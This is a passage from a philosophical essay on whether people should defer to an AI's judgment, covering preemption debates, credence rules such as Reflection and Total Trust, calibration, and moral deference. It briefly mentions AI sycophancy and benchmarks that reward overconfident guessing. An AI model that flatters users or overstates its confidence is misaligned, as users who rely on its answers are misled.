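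Keren adds that a believer, unlike someone who must either sell her shares or keep them, can suspend judgment. Suppose you accept the AI's answer only when you had reached it yourself. If your mistakes are independent of the AI's, you would hold 30 false beliefs instead of 100, but also 270 fewer true ones. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that you do best to suspend when it does. She also grants that a person who cares more about avoiding error than about believing truths may reasonably suspend more often. Her reply works if the AI has already used your reasons, because your disagreement is then no sign that it is wrong. But if your mistakes are independent, the AI is more likely to be wrong on the questions where you disagree, and it could not have identified those questions from its own doubts alone.

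The argument also assumes, as Raz says himself, that no other relevant information is available, but people often have some. You might be right on 70% of the questions overall but know that you are right on 95% of a certain kind. If you and the AI disagree about one of those, and the AI is no better on them than elsewhere, the odds are 19 to 9 in your favour, so you should overrule it. Lackey similarly proposes following an authority except where its claim is highly doubtful. This policy would be better than always following the authority, provided that your doubts are reliable enough. It also requires you to keep using your own reasons, because a claim can seem doubtful only in light of other things you believe.

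### Has the authority already considered your reasons?

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that an expert has usually already taken your reasons into account. In his example, a school pupil named Sara learns that Einstein denied that there is always a fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein surely knew about such experience and was better at judging how strong it was as evidence. If Sara weighs her experience together with his verdict, her credence will differ slightly from his, and any difference is more likely to be a mistake than an improvement. So his verdict gives her a reason to believe what he says and also a reason to stop using her own evidence about it.

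Grundmann developed this version of preemption with Jan Constantin. They think an authority's verdict is an *undercutting defeater* for a layperson's own assessment. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that some piece of evidence doesn't support what it seems to support. If you see widgets that look red and then learn that a red lamp is shining on them, their looking red is no longer a good reason to think they are red. Looking again wouldn't help, even if they still looked very red. Constantin and Grundmann's account makes preemption less mysterious than Zagzebski's does, because nearly all epistemologists accept undercutting defeaters.

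Grundmann's argument for preemption applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. Many philosophers who know the same literature on personal identity disagree about it and still regard one another as rational. If they are right about that, Grundmann's argument does not require a philosopher to give up her own reasons.

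Jäger doubts that people can generally assume an authority has considered their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who trained as a pilot. Bocheński carefully calculated that he should fly one route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and flew off without explaining. Bocheński did as he was told, but nothing in the story shows that the instructor had considered Bocheński's reasons or that those reasons were bad.

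In another case, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question is now outside the astronomer's field, because the layperson's eyesight is as good a method as any the astronomer has. Jäger finds this odd, since it would mean that the astronomer also loses his authority if the layperson *does* see the comet. The oddity seems to come from treating authority as something a person has or loses as a whole. Looking at a clear sky provides very strong evidence about whether a comet is visible, and that evidence outweighs anyone's prediction.

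An AI that has read most of what philosophers have published about duplication already knows their arguments, and it knows that many people feel that a duplicate is somebody new. It learns nothing from the fact that she feels this too. But it may learn something from an objection that she thought of herself and that the essay doesn't answer. She could put the objection to the AI and see how it responds. If it answered well, it would have used her reasons, though a merely fluent answer would look much the same to her.

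Grundmann accepts a surprising consequence of his view, which is that one moral philosopher should sometimes defer to another. He imagines that either Philippa Foot or Bernard Williams was slightly more reliable than the other. If the less reliable one had simply deferred, a fruitful debate would have ended. He replies that deferring would have been premature while each could expect the other to have arguments they hadn't yet shared. Once they had shared everything, the less reliable one should have deferred, if they could tell which one that was. So if the AI is the better judge, and its essay and replies disclose all its arguments, all twenty philosophers should end up deferring to it.

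### What a belief should rest on

So far the philosopher and the AI have mostly disagreed. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger argues that preemption causes the most trouble where they agree. Suppose she already believed, for good reasons, that the person survives, and then learns that the AI thinks so too. According to Zagzebski's thesis, she should now base her belief on the AI's word alone instead of on those reasons. She would give up good support for a belief that hasn't changed. She would also be only 90% sure, when she could have been 95% sure if her mistakes and the AI's are independent.

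Grundmann answers that it is still safer for a layperson to rely on the expert. If she reaches the right answer herself, she may have done so by luck, and she has better grounds for trusting the expert's competence than her own. This is a reason to prefer the expert's judgment to hers if she can use only one, but it doesn't explain why she can't use both.

Katherine Dormandy argues that a layperson should weigh her own reasons alongside an authority's belief. According to Jäger, Dormandy claims that an authority's belief and a good reason of one's own usually support a conclusion better together than the authority's belief does alone. For example, a hiker who has read a little botany may have her own grounds for calling a flower a gentian when her guide calls it one too. Defenders of preemption, who think the authority's belief should replace one's own reasons, object that this is double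 counting, because the guide has probably relied on the same grounds. Jäger replies that the hiker's reason is a different fact from the guide's believing something because of that reason.

The hiker's reason and the guide's verdict are distinct, but so are a laboratory slip and the nurse's copy of it, and a doctor who counts both counts one test twice. If the guide has weighed the hiker's reason properly, that reason makes the conclusion no more probable once she knows the guide's verdict. Dormandy's better point is that a hiker who kept her own grounds still has them to rely on if the guide turns out to be a fraud, just as the doctor still has the slip if the nurse proves careless.

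Dormandy proposes keeping the reasons that agree with the authority and giving no force to those that disagree, on the ground that the authority has already dealt with them. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. In the example with independent mistakes, you would be 95% sure of the AI's answer when you agreed with it and 90% sure when you didn't. Your credence would average almost 94%, although the AI is right only 90% of the time. So if you raise your credence when you agree with the AI, you have to lower it when you disagree.

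Jäger also objects that preemption neglects understanding. He calls Zagzebski's approach Hobbesian, after the philosopher who defended nearly absolute rulers, and prefers a Socratic one. Good teachers want their pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than drop those reasons and adopt the teacher's view. An authority can help them do this even without knowing the answer, as Plato's Socrates often did. Many people think this kind of understanding matters especially in ethics.

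Grundmann thinks that a layperson can have both if she takes them in order. She first believes what the expert says, then practises the reasoning without relying on it. Once it regularly leads her to the expert's answers, she has become an expert herself and can rely on it. This is a fair description of learning physics from a good physicist. But when nobody can check the answer, a philosopher who practised until her reasoning matched the AI's could sincerely say that she had worked it out herself, even though she had learned the AI's mistakes along with its insights.

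Lackey rejects the model of experts as authorities and proposes treating them as advisors, whose word is evidence and who should be able to explain it. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) she concludes that people should never believe preemptively, whether or not they agree with the authority. In one of her cases, Matilda, an oncologist, was off work when a patient's test results came in. Nancy, a competent colleague, tells her that the patient has pancreatic cancer but has no time to explain why, and Matilda gives the patient the diagnosis as her own. Lackey allows that Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but thinks she should not flatly assert it as the patient's doctor, because an expert who does so should be able to answer questions about it. A philosopher who endorses an essay she has not properly assessed does much the same, since listeners would reasonably assume that she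 had.

Lackey also hopes that the advisor model makes experts easier to identify. Even someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can tell which one explains things more clearly and listens better. These qualities are useful in a hospital's ethics consultant, but they are a poor guide to an AI's reliability, since developers can train a model to be clear and attentive without making it right about personal identity.

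### Bad authorities and outrageous claims

Lackey's objection about people raised among white supremacists becomes more serious if they also preempt, replacing their own reasons with the authority's word. Someone who merely gives a bad authority too much weight may change his mind as contrary evidence piles up, but someone who has replaced his reasons has nothing left to weigh the authority's word against, and little incentive to look for more evidence. Lackey warns that if he ever loses faith in the authority, he will have spent years ignoring the evidence he now needs. Under Zagzebski's version of her thesis for communities, I may believe what "We" believe if the result will survive my reflection better than what I would work out independently of Us. Nearly any shared belief could pass that test in an insular group.

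Some claims should make even a loyal follower suspicious. In Zagzebski's version of the 4,000-pill example, the doctor wants you to take that many every hour. She says you may stop regarding him as an authority, because you trust your belief that this is too many pills more than your belief that he is a good guide to your health. Lackey thinks this exception undermines her view. The rule is now to always follow an authority unless you have strong evidence that he isn't one, and to apply it you have to compare what he says with everything else you know.

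Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. If the doctor's word has left your own medical reasons with no weight, you can't use them to dismiss the doctor, just as you can't use the widgets' red appearance to prove that there is no red lamp. He thinks an authority's verdict preempts only reasons from the authority's own field, so laypeople can still test it against logic, other disciplines and other experts. If a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, the fact that you have never heard of anyone doing so suggests that other doctors would disagree. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, physics gives you grounds for doubt even if you must leave the meteorology to him.

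Grundmann works through eight outrageous claims and finds that this method rules out six. It can fail for the pills and for a pastor who tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann concedes that people in a community cut off from other doctors and other moral teachers could rationally believe both claims. He finds this acceptable because being rational does not guarantee being right.

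He also denies that a claim's outrageousness is itself a reason to reject it, since many true claims strike laypeople as obviously false. If a rope lying tight around the equator were made 12 metres longer and lifted evenly, it would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground, though most people expect almost no gap. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the player may then switch to the remaining door. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but studies find that about 85% of people keep their first choice.

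In these puzzles, however, anyone can check the surprising answer with a calculation or a few dozen trials. No such check is available if the AI concludes that a person survives the destruction of their body and a philosopher finds this absurd. Her sense of absurdity is a reason that belongs to the field, so under Grundmann's rule she could not use it against an AI she had accepted as an authority. She could still point out that many other philosophers disagree with the AI, but that would help only if they had not accepted the same authority.

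### Lange's rule for AI

Lange applies this debate to AI, using the name *AI preemptionism* for the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace a user's own reasons for and against a claim. He sees why people might find this attractive, since some systems in narrow fields outperform specialists and don't get tired or worry about their careers. But he thinks three of the standard objections are stronger against AI than against human authorities.

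One objection is that authorities miss things. Users who know how often a system is right but can't see how it reasons may assume that it has considered whatever they have in mind, and so defer to it more completely than they would to a person. The objection about corrupt communities is also stronger for AI, because AI systems can shape what people read and believe without their noticing. Lange adds that the systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn us about a human expert. Finally, preemption requires people to give up their own reasons, and a system that returns only a verdict gives them no others. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis no longer understands the reasons for what she believes.

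These arguments apply more to a program that classifies scans than to one that writes philosophy. An AI's essay consists of reasons, and a language model can express doubt or look for weaknesses in its own argument if someone asks. The third objection is therefore weaker for an AI philosopher. The worry about missed considerations remains, and may be greater, because a long, well-organised essay gives the impression that its author has thought of everything.

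Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors;
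- a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI has plausibly not considered.

Otherwise, she defers. Lange thinks this would keep experts from losing their skills, since they would have to stay alert for the four conditions. It would also justify human oversight as a way of getting things right, apart from any moral or political reason for it. He expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, though he thinks some carefully tested medical imaging tools come close.

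The word "otherwise" makes it hard to tell how far this differs from preemption with exceptions. Grundmann also exempts questions outside the expert's field, evidence that the expert lacks, and cases where other experts disagree. Lange writes that users who find reasons the AI might have missed can *reintroduce* them, which suggests that those reasons were out of use before. Hauswald's *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises softened versions of preemption, some of them because they can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Under Lange's rule, she may keep disagreeing only while one of his conditions holds, however strong her own reasons seem.

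His definition suggests the opposite. If the AI's output joins the user's own reasons, those reasons should affect her credence even when no condition applies. If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, she should be 95% sure of the AI's answer when she had reached it herself and 79% sure when she had not. Bokros has worked out a weighted rule of this kind. Lange's rule, though, is about whether to believe a claim or its negation, and in the 90% and 70% example, weighing one's reasons and replacing them always lead to the same answer. To tell which policy a user was following, we would need to ask how sure she was and what she had thought before she saw the AI's answer.

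## Setting a degree of belief from an expert's opinion

Suppose the AI adds at the end of its essay that it is 90% sure the person survives. Whether a philosopher lets this opinion replace her own reasons or weighs it along with them, she still has to set her own credence. The simplest rule is to copy the AI's. Philosophers have proposed other rules because copying fails in several kinds of cases.

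### Copying the expert's credence

Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* in 1984 as a rule about a person's own future opinions. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, states it roughly like this: if you suppose that your credences tomorrow will be such and such, then on that supposition your credences today should be the same. Haim Gaifman extended the idea to other people. For him, an expert for you is anyone whose credences you treat in this way:

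your credence in a claim, given that the expert's credence in it is x = x

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, applies this to a weather forecaster. Given that her credence in rain is 60%, his is 60% too.

The rule also requires that, before you hear the forecast, your credence equal the average of the forecasts you think she might give, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you think there is a three in four chance that she will say 80% and a one in four chance that she will say 20%, you should already be 65% sure of rain.

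Adopting your future self's opinions is a bad idea if you expect to become a worse judge. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. Elga repeats some milder examples. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive, and Joe expects to have forgotten in a year what he ate for breakfast today. Neither should adopt his future opinions now. Spohn responds by adding a backward-looking rule that when your judgment has got worse, you should go by what you thought before. His general principle is that you should follow whichever state of mind you take to be superior. Spohn leaves it to you to judge which that is, so the principle doesn't help you find an expert.

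Elga thinks there is hardly anyone whose credence we should adopt no matter what it is. If his forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

### More information or better judgment

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall distinguishes two reasons someone can be worth following. A *database expert* has more information than you do, while an *analyst expert* is better at working out what one claim implies about another. A newcomer to the philosophy of personal identity could treat the AI as a database expert, because it has information from a literature he has never read. The twenty philosophers have read most of that literature, so for them the AI would have to be an analyst expert.

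Copying a credence makes sense only if the expert has all your information and handles it at least as well as you would. Suppose she handles it well but lacks something you know. Elga's advice is to treat her as a *guru*, which means adopting the credence she would have if she learned what you know:

your credence in H, given that the expert's credences are P′ = P′(H | X)

Here X is your extra evidence. In Elga's example, he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should take her forecast into account without adopting the 5% as his own.

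To illustrate with invented figures, she expects rain on 50 out of 1,000 days like this one, which is where her 5% comes from. She also thinks that somebody seeds the clouds on 20 of those days, and that it rains on 12 of the 20. Her credence in rain given seeding is therefore 12/20, or 60%. Since Elga knows that the clouds were seeded, he should rely on her knowledge of how much difference seeding makes and be 60% sure of rain.

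The rule works only if you can tell how the expert would respond to your evidence. Bokros, who defines authority by comparing expected accuracy, doubts that people often can. In her example, an amateur detective finds something that the police have missed and that seems to incriminate suspect B. The chief inspector suspects A and has a much fuller file, which might show that the new evidence points to A. The obvious remedy is to hand over the evidence and wait for the inspector's new opinion.

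This is easier with an AI than with a chief inspector, because a user can type in her evidence and ask again. To guard against sycophancy, she could start a fresh conversation and present the evidence without saying which conclusion she thinks it supports.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection also fails when experts are *modest*, meaning that they aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones worth following. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example that has only two possibilities. Its figures fit a case where one of two AI models, A and B, has a hidden fault, and you want to follow the sound one, whichever it is. Model A is 70% sure that A is the sound one, and model B is 60% sure that B is.

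Now suppose that the expert is A. Reflection then requires you to adopt A's opinions, including its credence of 0.7 that A is sound. But you have just supposed that A is sound, so your credence in that must also be 1, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for an expert with any self-doubt.

If Reflection were a complete account of deference, you could defer only to experts who you were sure had no doubts about themselves, which would exclude many of the best experts.

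The usual repair is a principle called New Reflection. Supposing that the expert has certain opinions, you adopt the opinions they would have *if they learned that they were the expert*. This is the guru rule with "A is the sound one" as the extra evidence. If A learned this, it would be certain that it was sound, and on the same supposition you are certain of it too, which removes the contradiction.

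New Reflection also lets you "defer" to an expert who you know is wrong. In a variant of the story, each model is 80% sure that the other is sound and only 20% sure that it is sound itself. You are undecided between them. On the supposition that A is sound, you are certain that A is sound, and A would be too if it learned this. The same goes for B, so you satisfy New Reflection perfectly. Yet you know that the sound model, whichever it is, is 80% sure that the unsound one is sound. Your 50% is closer to the truth than its 20%. New Reflection allows this because it concerns only what the expert would think once its self-doubt had gone, not what it thinks now.

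### Deferring as handing over decisions

Dorst and colleagues propose a different test. You defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather have someone decide for you using the expert's credences than decide using your own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. The decision still has to serve your aims, and only the beliefs behind it come from the expert.

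Suppose you have to bet a dollar on which model is sound. If your credence in each is 50%, you expect to break even whichever you choose. Now suppose an assistant who knows which model is sound places the bet for you, following that model's credences. In the original story, each model favours itself, so the assistant bets on the sound model and you are certain to win a dollar. In the altered story, each model favours the other, so the assistant bets on the unsound model and you are certain to lose a dollar.

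To check every possible decision would take forever, so Dorst and colleagues looked for a condition on credences that amounts to the same thing. They call it Total Trust:

E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

E stands for an estimate, which is the average of a quantity's possible values, weighted by one's credence in each. If you suppose that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too. A claim counts as a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so your estimate of it is your credence in it.

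The words "at least" allow the expert to be modest. In the original story, if you suppose that the expert's credence that A is sound is at least 0.7, then the expert must be A, so your own credence that A is sound rises to 1, which is at least 0.7. In the altered story, if you suppose that the expert's credence that A is sound is at least 0.8, then the expert must be B, so your credence falls to 0 and you violate Total Trust.

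| May someone who is undecided defer to the sound model? | Each model favours itself | Each model favours the other |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | No | No |
| New Reflection | Yes | Yes |
| Total Trust | Yes | No |

The condition has to cover all quantities, not just claims. Dorst had conjectured that claims, including conditional ones, would be enough, but his co-authors found a counterexample with the help of a computer. In it, you give three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet would win you 29 in the first, lose you 3 in the second and lose you 13 in the third. Your expected loss is 0.26, so you would turn the bet down. Everyone who might be the expert would take it, even though you trust the expert on every claim.

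Total Trust also limits an expert's self-doubt. Model A's credence in its own soundness has to lie between 1, the credence it would have if it learned that it was sound, and its rival's credence in the same claim. Self-doubt may therefore move an expert's credence towards a rival's but not past it. A's credence of 0.7 meets this condition in the original story, where the rival's is 0.4. In the altered story, A's credence is 0.2 and the rival's is 0.8, so the condition fails.

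Your own credence also has to lie within the range of the possible experts' credences, which in the original story runs from 0.4 to 0.7. If you were already 90% sure that A was sound, you would accept a bet that won you $1 if A was sound and lost you $4 if it wasn't. Neither model would accept that bet, so you would not want either to decide for you.

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert's estimate of some quantity exactly when you expect it to be more accurate than your own on *every* reasonable measure of accuracy. (If you are certain that the two estimates are the same, you expect them to be equally accurate.) Roughly, a measure is reasonable if people who want a good score do best by reporting what they really think. The Brier score is one such measure, but expecting the expert to do better on the Brier score alone isn't enough for total trust.

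For example, suppose an overconfident AI answers yes/no questions, always says it is 90% sure, and is right 80% of the time. Its average Brier score is 0.17, which beats the 0.25 you would get by staying at 50%, so it is an authority for you by Bokros's definition. Now suppose you can take a bet that wins $1 if the AI's answer is right and loses $5 if it is wrong. If you trusted the 90% figure, you would expect to gain 40 cents per bet, but you would lose 20 cents on average. You would benefit from accepting the AI's answers, but not from using its stated confidence to decide how much to risk.

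### Deferring on some questions only

So far, deferring has meant deferring about everything, which Dorst and colleagues call *global* deference. This suits an idealised expert, such as the objective chances, but real deference is nearly always *local*. You trust the forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. In the local version of their test, you defer to an expert on a question if you would let them make any decision whose outcome depends only on the answer to that question.

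For experts without self-doubt, global Total Trust and global Reflection are equivalent, but the local versions are not. In one of their examples, slightly retold, an expert is certain of "yes" in a quarter of cases and certain of "no" in another quarter, and is always right when certain. In the remaining half, the expert says "60% yes", although the answer is "yes" only half the time. Someone who hears "60%" should be 50% sure, so Reflection fails. But Total Trust holds, because the answer is "yes" two thirds of the time when the expert says at least 60%, and one third of the time when the expert says 60% or less. You should let this expert make any decision that depends on the question, because what you gain from the certain answers outweighs what you lose from the slightly mistaken ones.

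It can be right to hand a decision to an expert in advance and still wrong to adopt the expert's degree of belief once you have heard it. A company that lets an AI place orders overnight hands over decisions before it knows what the AI will conclude. A philosopher reading an essay has already seen the conclusion, so she needs to know how likely it is to be true given that the expert is 90% confident in it.

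Dorst and colleagues proved the link with accuracy for each quantity separately. They also expected Total Trust and the power-of-attorney test to agree question by question, but left half of that as a conjecture.

### When you aren't sure who is the better judge

A philosopher will rarely be certain that the AI is a better judge than she is. For such cases, Bokros proposes a weighted average:

new credence = (AI's credence × probability that the AI is the better judge) + (your earlier credence × probability that it isn't)

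Suppose the philosopher was 30% sure that the person survives, the AI is 90% sure, and she thinks the probability that it is the better judge is 0.7. Her new credence should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If she put that probability at 0.99, her new credence would be about 0.89, very close to the AI's. Bokros expects most dealings between laypeople and experts to resemble this second case. But Bokros concludes that one's own opinion always keeps some influence, because nobody should be completely certain that someone else is the better judge. This supports the total evidence view over preemption, although the difference will often be too small to notice.

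The weight you give an expert's opinion must be your confidence, after hearing it, that the expert is the better judge. You may have been 99% sure that the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour was the better judge of your health, but if you kept that weight, you would be nearly as convinced as he is that the pills will help. Bokros, like Zagzebski, treats the absurd claim as evidence against the doctor. You are far more likely to have misjudged him (one chance in a hundred) than to benefit from so many pills (say, one in a million), so the weight should fall sharply.

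The rule can be too cautious in another way. An average never falls outside the two credences that go into it, so if you and the AI are both 80% sure, you stay at 80%. That is reasonable if you both relied on the same evidence, as Bokros assumes. If you each reached 80% from separate evidence, you should now be more than 80% sure.

The rule also requires the user to supply the weight, which is the hardest part. Elga offers no general method for choosing it, since judging a dentist takes different evidence from judging a mathematics professor or a gossipy neighbour.

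### Two experts who may disagree

People can ask a second AI or a human specialist as well, and then copying runs into a problem of its own. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, imagines two reliable weather forecasters, say one on the radio and one on television. You might want your credences to meet four conditions:

- you are not certain that their forecasts will be the same;
- if you hear only that the radio forecaster says x, your credence in rain is x;
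- if you hear only that the television forecaster says x, your credence in rain is x;
- if you hear both, your credence is a weighted average of the two, with fixed weights.

Gallow proves that no credences that obey the laws of probability can meet all four.

Suppose that each forecaster will give a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, that they are as likely to agree as to disagree, and that you weight them equally. The radio forecaster says 1/3. If the television forecaster also says 1/3, your credence will be 1/3, and if he says 2/3, it will be 1/2. Before you hear the television forecast, your credence should be the average of these, 5/12. But you were supposed to adopt the radio forecaster's 1/3. Schwarz's blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* (2019) gives the general reason. When one forecaster has given the lowest forecast that either could give, the other's forecast can only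 raise your credence or leave it unchanged.

Gallow sees two ways to resolve this. You can stop adopting a forecaster's probability when you hear from only one, and accept that hearing only "1/3" should leave you with a probability of 5/12. Or you can rank the forecasters and always follow the higher-ranked one when they disagree. The lower-ranked forecaster's opinion then matters only as evidence of what the higher-ranked one thinks.

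Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in an article also called *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result from averages to any rule that puts you strictly between two experts who disagree and leaves you with their shared credence when they agree. Their proof assumes that each expert has only finitely many possible forecasts. They also give an example in which two kindergarten teachers each recall one feature of the cookie that a child ate, and use it to estimate the chance that it contained peanut butter. The teacher who remembers its colour will say 40% or 60%, and the one who remembers its shape will say 30% or 70%. If you combine their opinions by such a rule, you can copy the first teacher's credence when you hear it alone, but not the second's. Oddly, whether you can trust one expert then depends on what the other might say. Wroński and Gyenis suspect that the conditions don't properly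 capture what it is to trust someone.

In practice the damage may be small. In one of their examples, the experts disagree only 4% of the time, and you can copy one exactly and the other to within 0.002. They also try a rule that multiplies the experts' odds. If the teachers say 60% and 70%, you end up at about 78%, higher than either. This rule lets you copy both teachers, but it fails for some other pairs of experts.

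Schwarz concludes that no single rule suits every disagreement. If two detectives have examined different evidence and each is 80% sure that Jones did it, you should probably be more than 80% sure. If someone has looked out of the window and seen rain, that should overrule any forecast. If two AIs learned from much the same text, multiplying their odds would probably count some of the same evidence twice. How far a user should go beyond the average of the two AIs' opinions depends on how often both are wrong together, which the user can't work out from the accuracy of each alone.

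### What an AI's "90% sure" is worth

When an AI says it is 90% sure, a user needs to know how often it is right when it says that. An AI is *calibrated* if the claims it gives 90% turn out true 90% of the time, and so on for other percentages. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration by comparing the forecasts with the weather. If the AI's stated credence is all the user has to go on, she should copy it only if the AI is calibrated on questions of that kind. If she knows that its "90%" claims come true 80% of the time, she can read "90%" as 80% and safely bet on that basis, even though the AI is overconfident. But calibration alone doesn't make an AI useful. If half the answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes", an AI that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her work out which ones they are.

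The way developers test models can discourage calibration. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most popular benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure then scores better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model how sure it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is right with probability p then scores p − 9(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is better than the zero points for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.9.

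Even if a model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, its prose may not convey that confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' confidence. The study used models that have since been replaced, and its questions were multiple-choice or short-answer. But an essay on personal identity is almost all explanation, so its readers have good reason to be careful.

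Measuring an AI's calibration requires knowing the right answers. Without them, a user can still check whether the AI's credences fit together. Its credences in a claim and in the claim's denial should add up to 1, and they shouldn't change when she rewords the question. If it predicts that it would be less sure after another hour's thought, it should be less sure now. An AI's credences aren't worth copying if it fails these tests, but they could still be inaccurate if it passes them all.

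A philosopher who has no track record for the AI can still make some use of its 90% confidence that the person survives. Suppose she was undecided beforehand and thinks it equally likely that the AI is calibrated on such questions and that it does no better than a coin toss. She should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% sure that the person survives. If the AI's confidence were 99%, she should still be only about 75% sure.

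## Deferring on moral and philosophical questions

The rules for setting a credence are the same for every subject, so if an AI is reliable enough, you may defer to it about right and wrong just as you would about the weather. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Nobody thinks less of a driver for relying on the map, but something seems wrong with a man who asks his phone whether he may break a promise and follows its answer without knowing the reasons for it. Howell thinks this unease would remain even if moral questions had objective answers and some people were experts on them.

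Personal identity is also a moral question, because if the person doesn't survive, whoever operates the duplicating machine kills him. Suppose a health ministry asks one of the twenty philosophers whether to let hospitals use the machine on dying patients, and she relies on the AI for her answer. Is she doing anything worse than a doctor who relies on a scan? Sreenivasan (2015) says in *A Plea for Moral Deference* that most philosophers in this debate think moral deference is always somehow objectionable, even if sometimes permissible. He thinks there is nothing wrong with it.

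### Finding someone to defer to

Sarah McGrath argued in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that experts are easiest to identify when we have an independent, uncontroversial way to check who is getting things right. We have no check on moral judges like the one the weather provides on forecasters. Lackey quotes this argument and adds that people who disagree about a moral question often also disagree about related questions and about who the experts are.

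Without such a check, people fall back on their own moral judgment. McGrath (2023) explains in *Moral knowledge precis* that we tend to credit people with unusually good moral judgment when they mostly agree with us. When someone often disagrees with us, we generally don't conclude that her judgment is better than ours. An AI with better moral judgment than ours could therefore look to us like one with worse judgment. Cholbi argues that even what makes someone a moral expert depends on which moral theory is correct. For instance, if the right act is the one with the best consequences, an expert has to be good at predicting consequences, a skill that would matter less if morality consisted of a few strict duties.

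Sreenivasan replies that deference doesn't require experts in any grand sense, only that some people have learned more about morality than others. Parents usually know more about it than their children, and this doesn't change on the day the child comes of age. Moral knowledge can also be narrow. In his example, a poor cousin who is coming to town for a job interview asks to stay in Sreenivasan's tiny flat. Sreenivasan could let him sleep on the floor, pay for a hotel or ask a friend with a bigger place to put him up, and he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. His friend Gina, a model of generosity, tells him it doesn't. She can be a reliable judge of this without being good at weighing generosity against every other moral consideration, which is much harder.

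Sreenivasan stipulates that he knows Gina to be reliable, so the example doesn't show how he could have found out. But people sometimes have evidence about who is reliable that doesn't depend on knowing the right answers. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows that she is bad at noticing sexism and that a colleague is good at it. She also quotes Paulina Sliwa, who points out that someone who suspects her moral judgment is biased can't rely on further thought to correct it, because that thought may be biased too. If our philosopher owned shares in the company that makes the machine, she would have a good reason to prefer a disinterested colleague's opinion to her own, whatever the truth about survival.

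McGrath doesn't conclude that people should never defer. She thinks they first acquire moral knowledge by absorbing the beliefs of those around them, and can have it without being able to justify it. Her argument is more of a problem for someone who wants to defer to an AI about survival than it is for Gina. That question isn't narrow in the way Gina's is, and a philosopher with no shares in the company has no particular reason to think herself more biased than the AI.

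### Having the answer without understanding it

Even if the philosopher could be sure that the AI was right, she might not understand why. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that this lack of understanding is the problem with moral deference. A person who takes Gina's word learns that he needn't pay for the hotel, but not why generosity doesn't require it. Hills also holds that an action done without this understanding lacks moral worth, even if it is right.

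McGrath thinks moral deference falls short in two ways that deference on other subjects does not. We expect people to be able to give reasons for their moral views, whereas we don't expect a patient to explain his diagnosis. A morally ideal person also does the right thing *for the reasons that make it right*. Someone who acts on another's word can't meet this ideal, even if he thereby knows what is right.

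Sreenivasan agrees that understanding is valuable and that deferring means going without it. But he argues that if he can't work out for himself what generosity requires, he can only defer to Gina, guess or do nothing, and he won't understand the answer in any of these cases. The value of understanding then gives him no reason to choose one over another, and Gina is more likely to be right than a guess. If he *could* work out the answer, understanding would count in favour of doing so, but he would have to weigh it against the importance of getting the answer right and his chances of doing so. Sreenivasan reports that Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, makes the stronger claim that working the answer out is never the best option when deferring is more likely to lead to the right one.

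Enoch's position is persuasive when a mistake would harm other people. A philosopher who gave the ministry worse advice because she wanted to work it out herself would be putting her own moral development ahead of the patients' lives.

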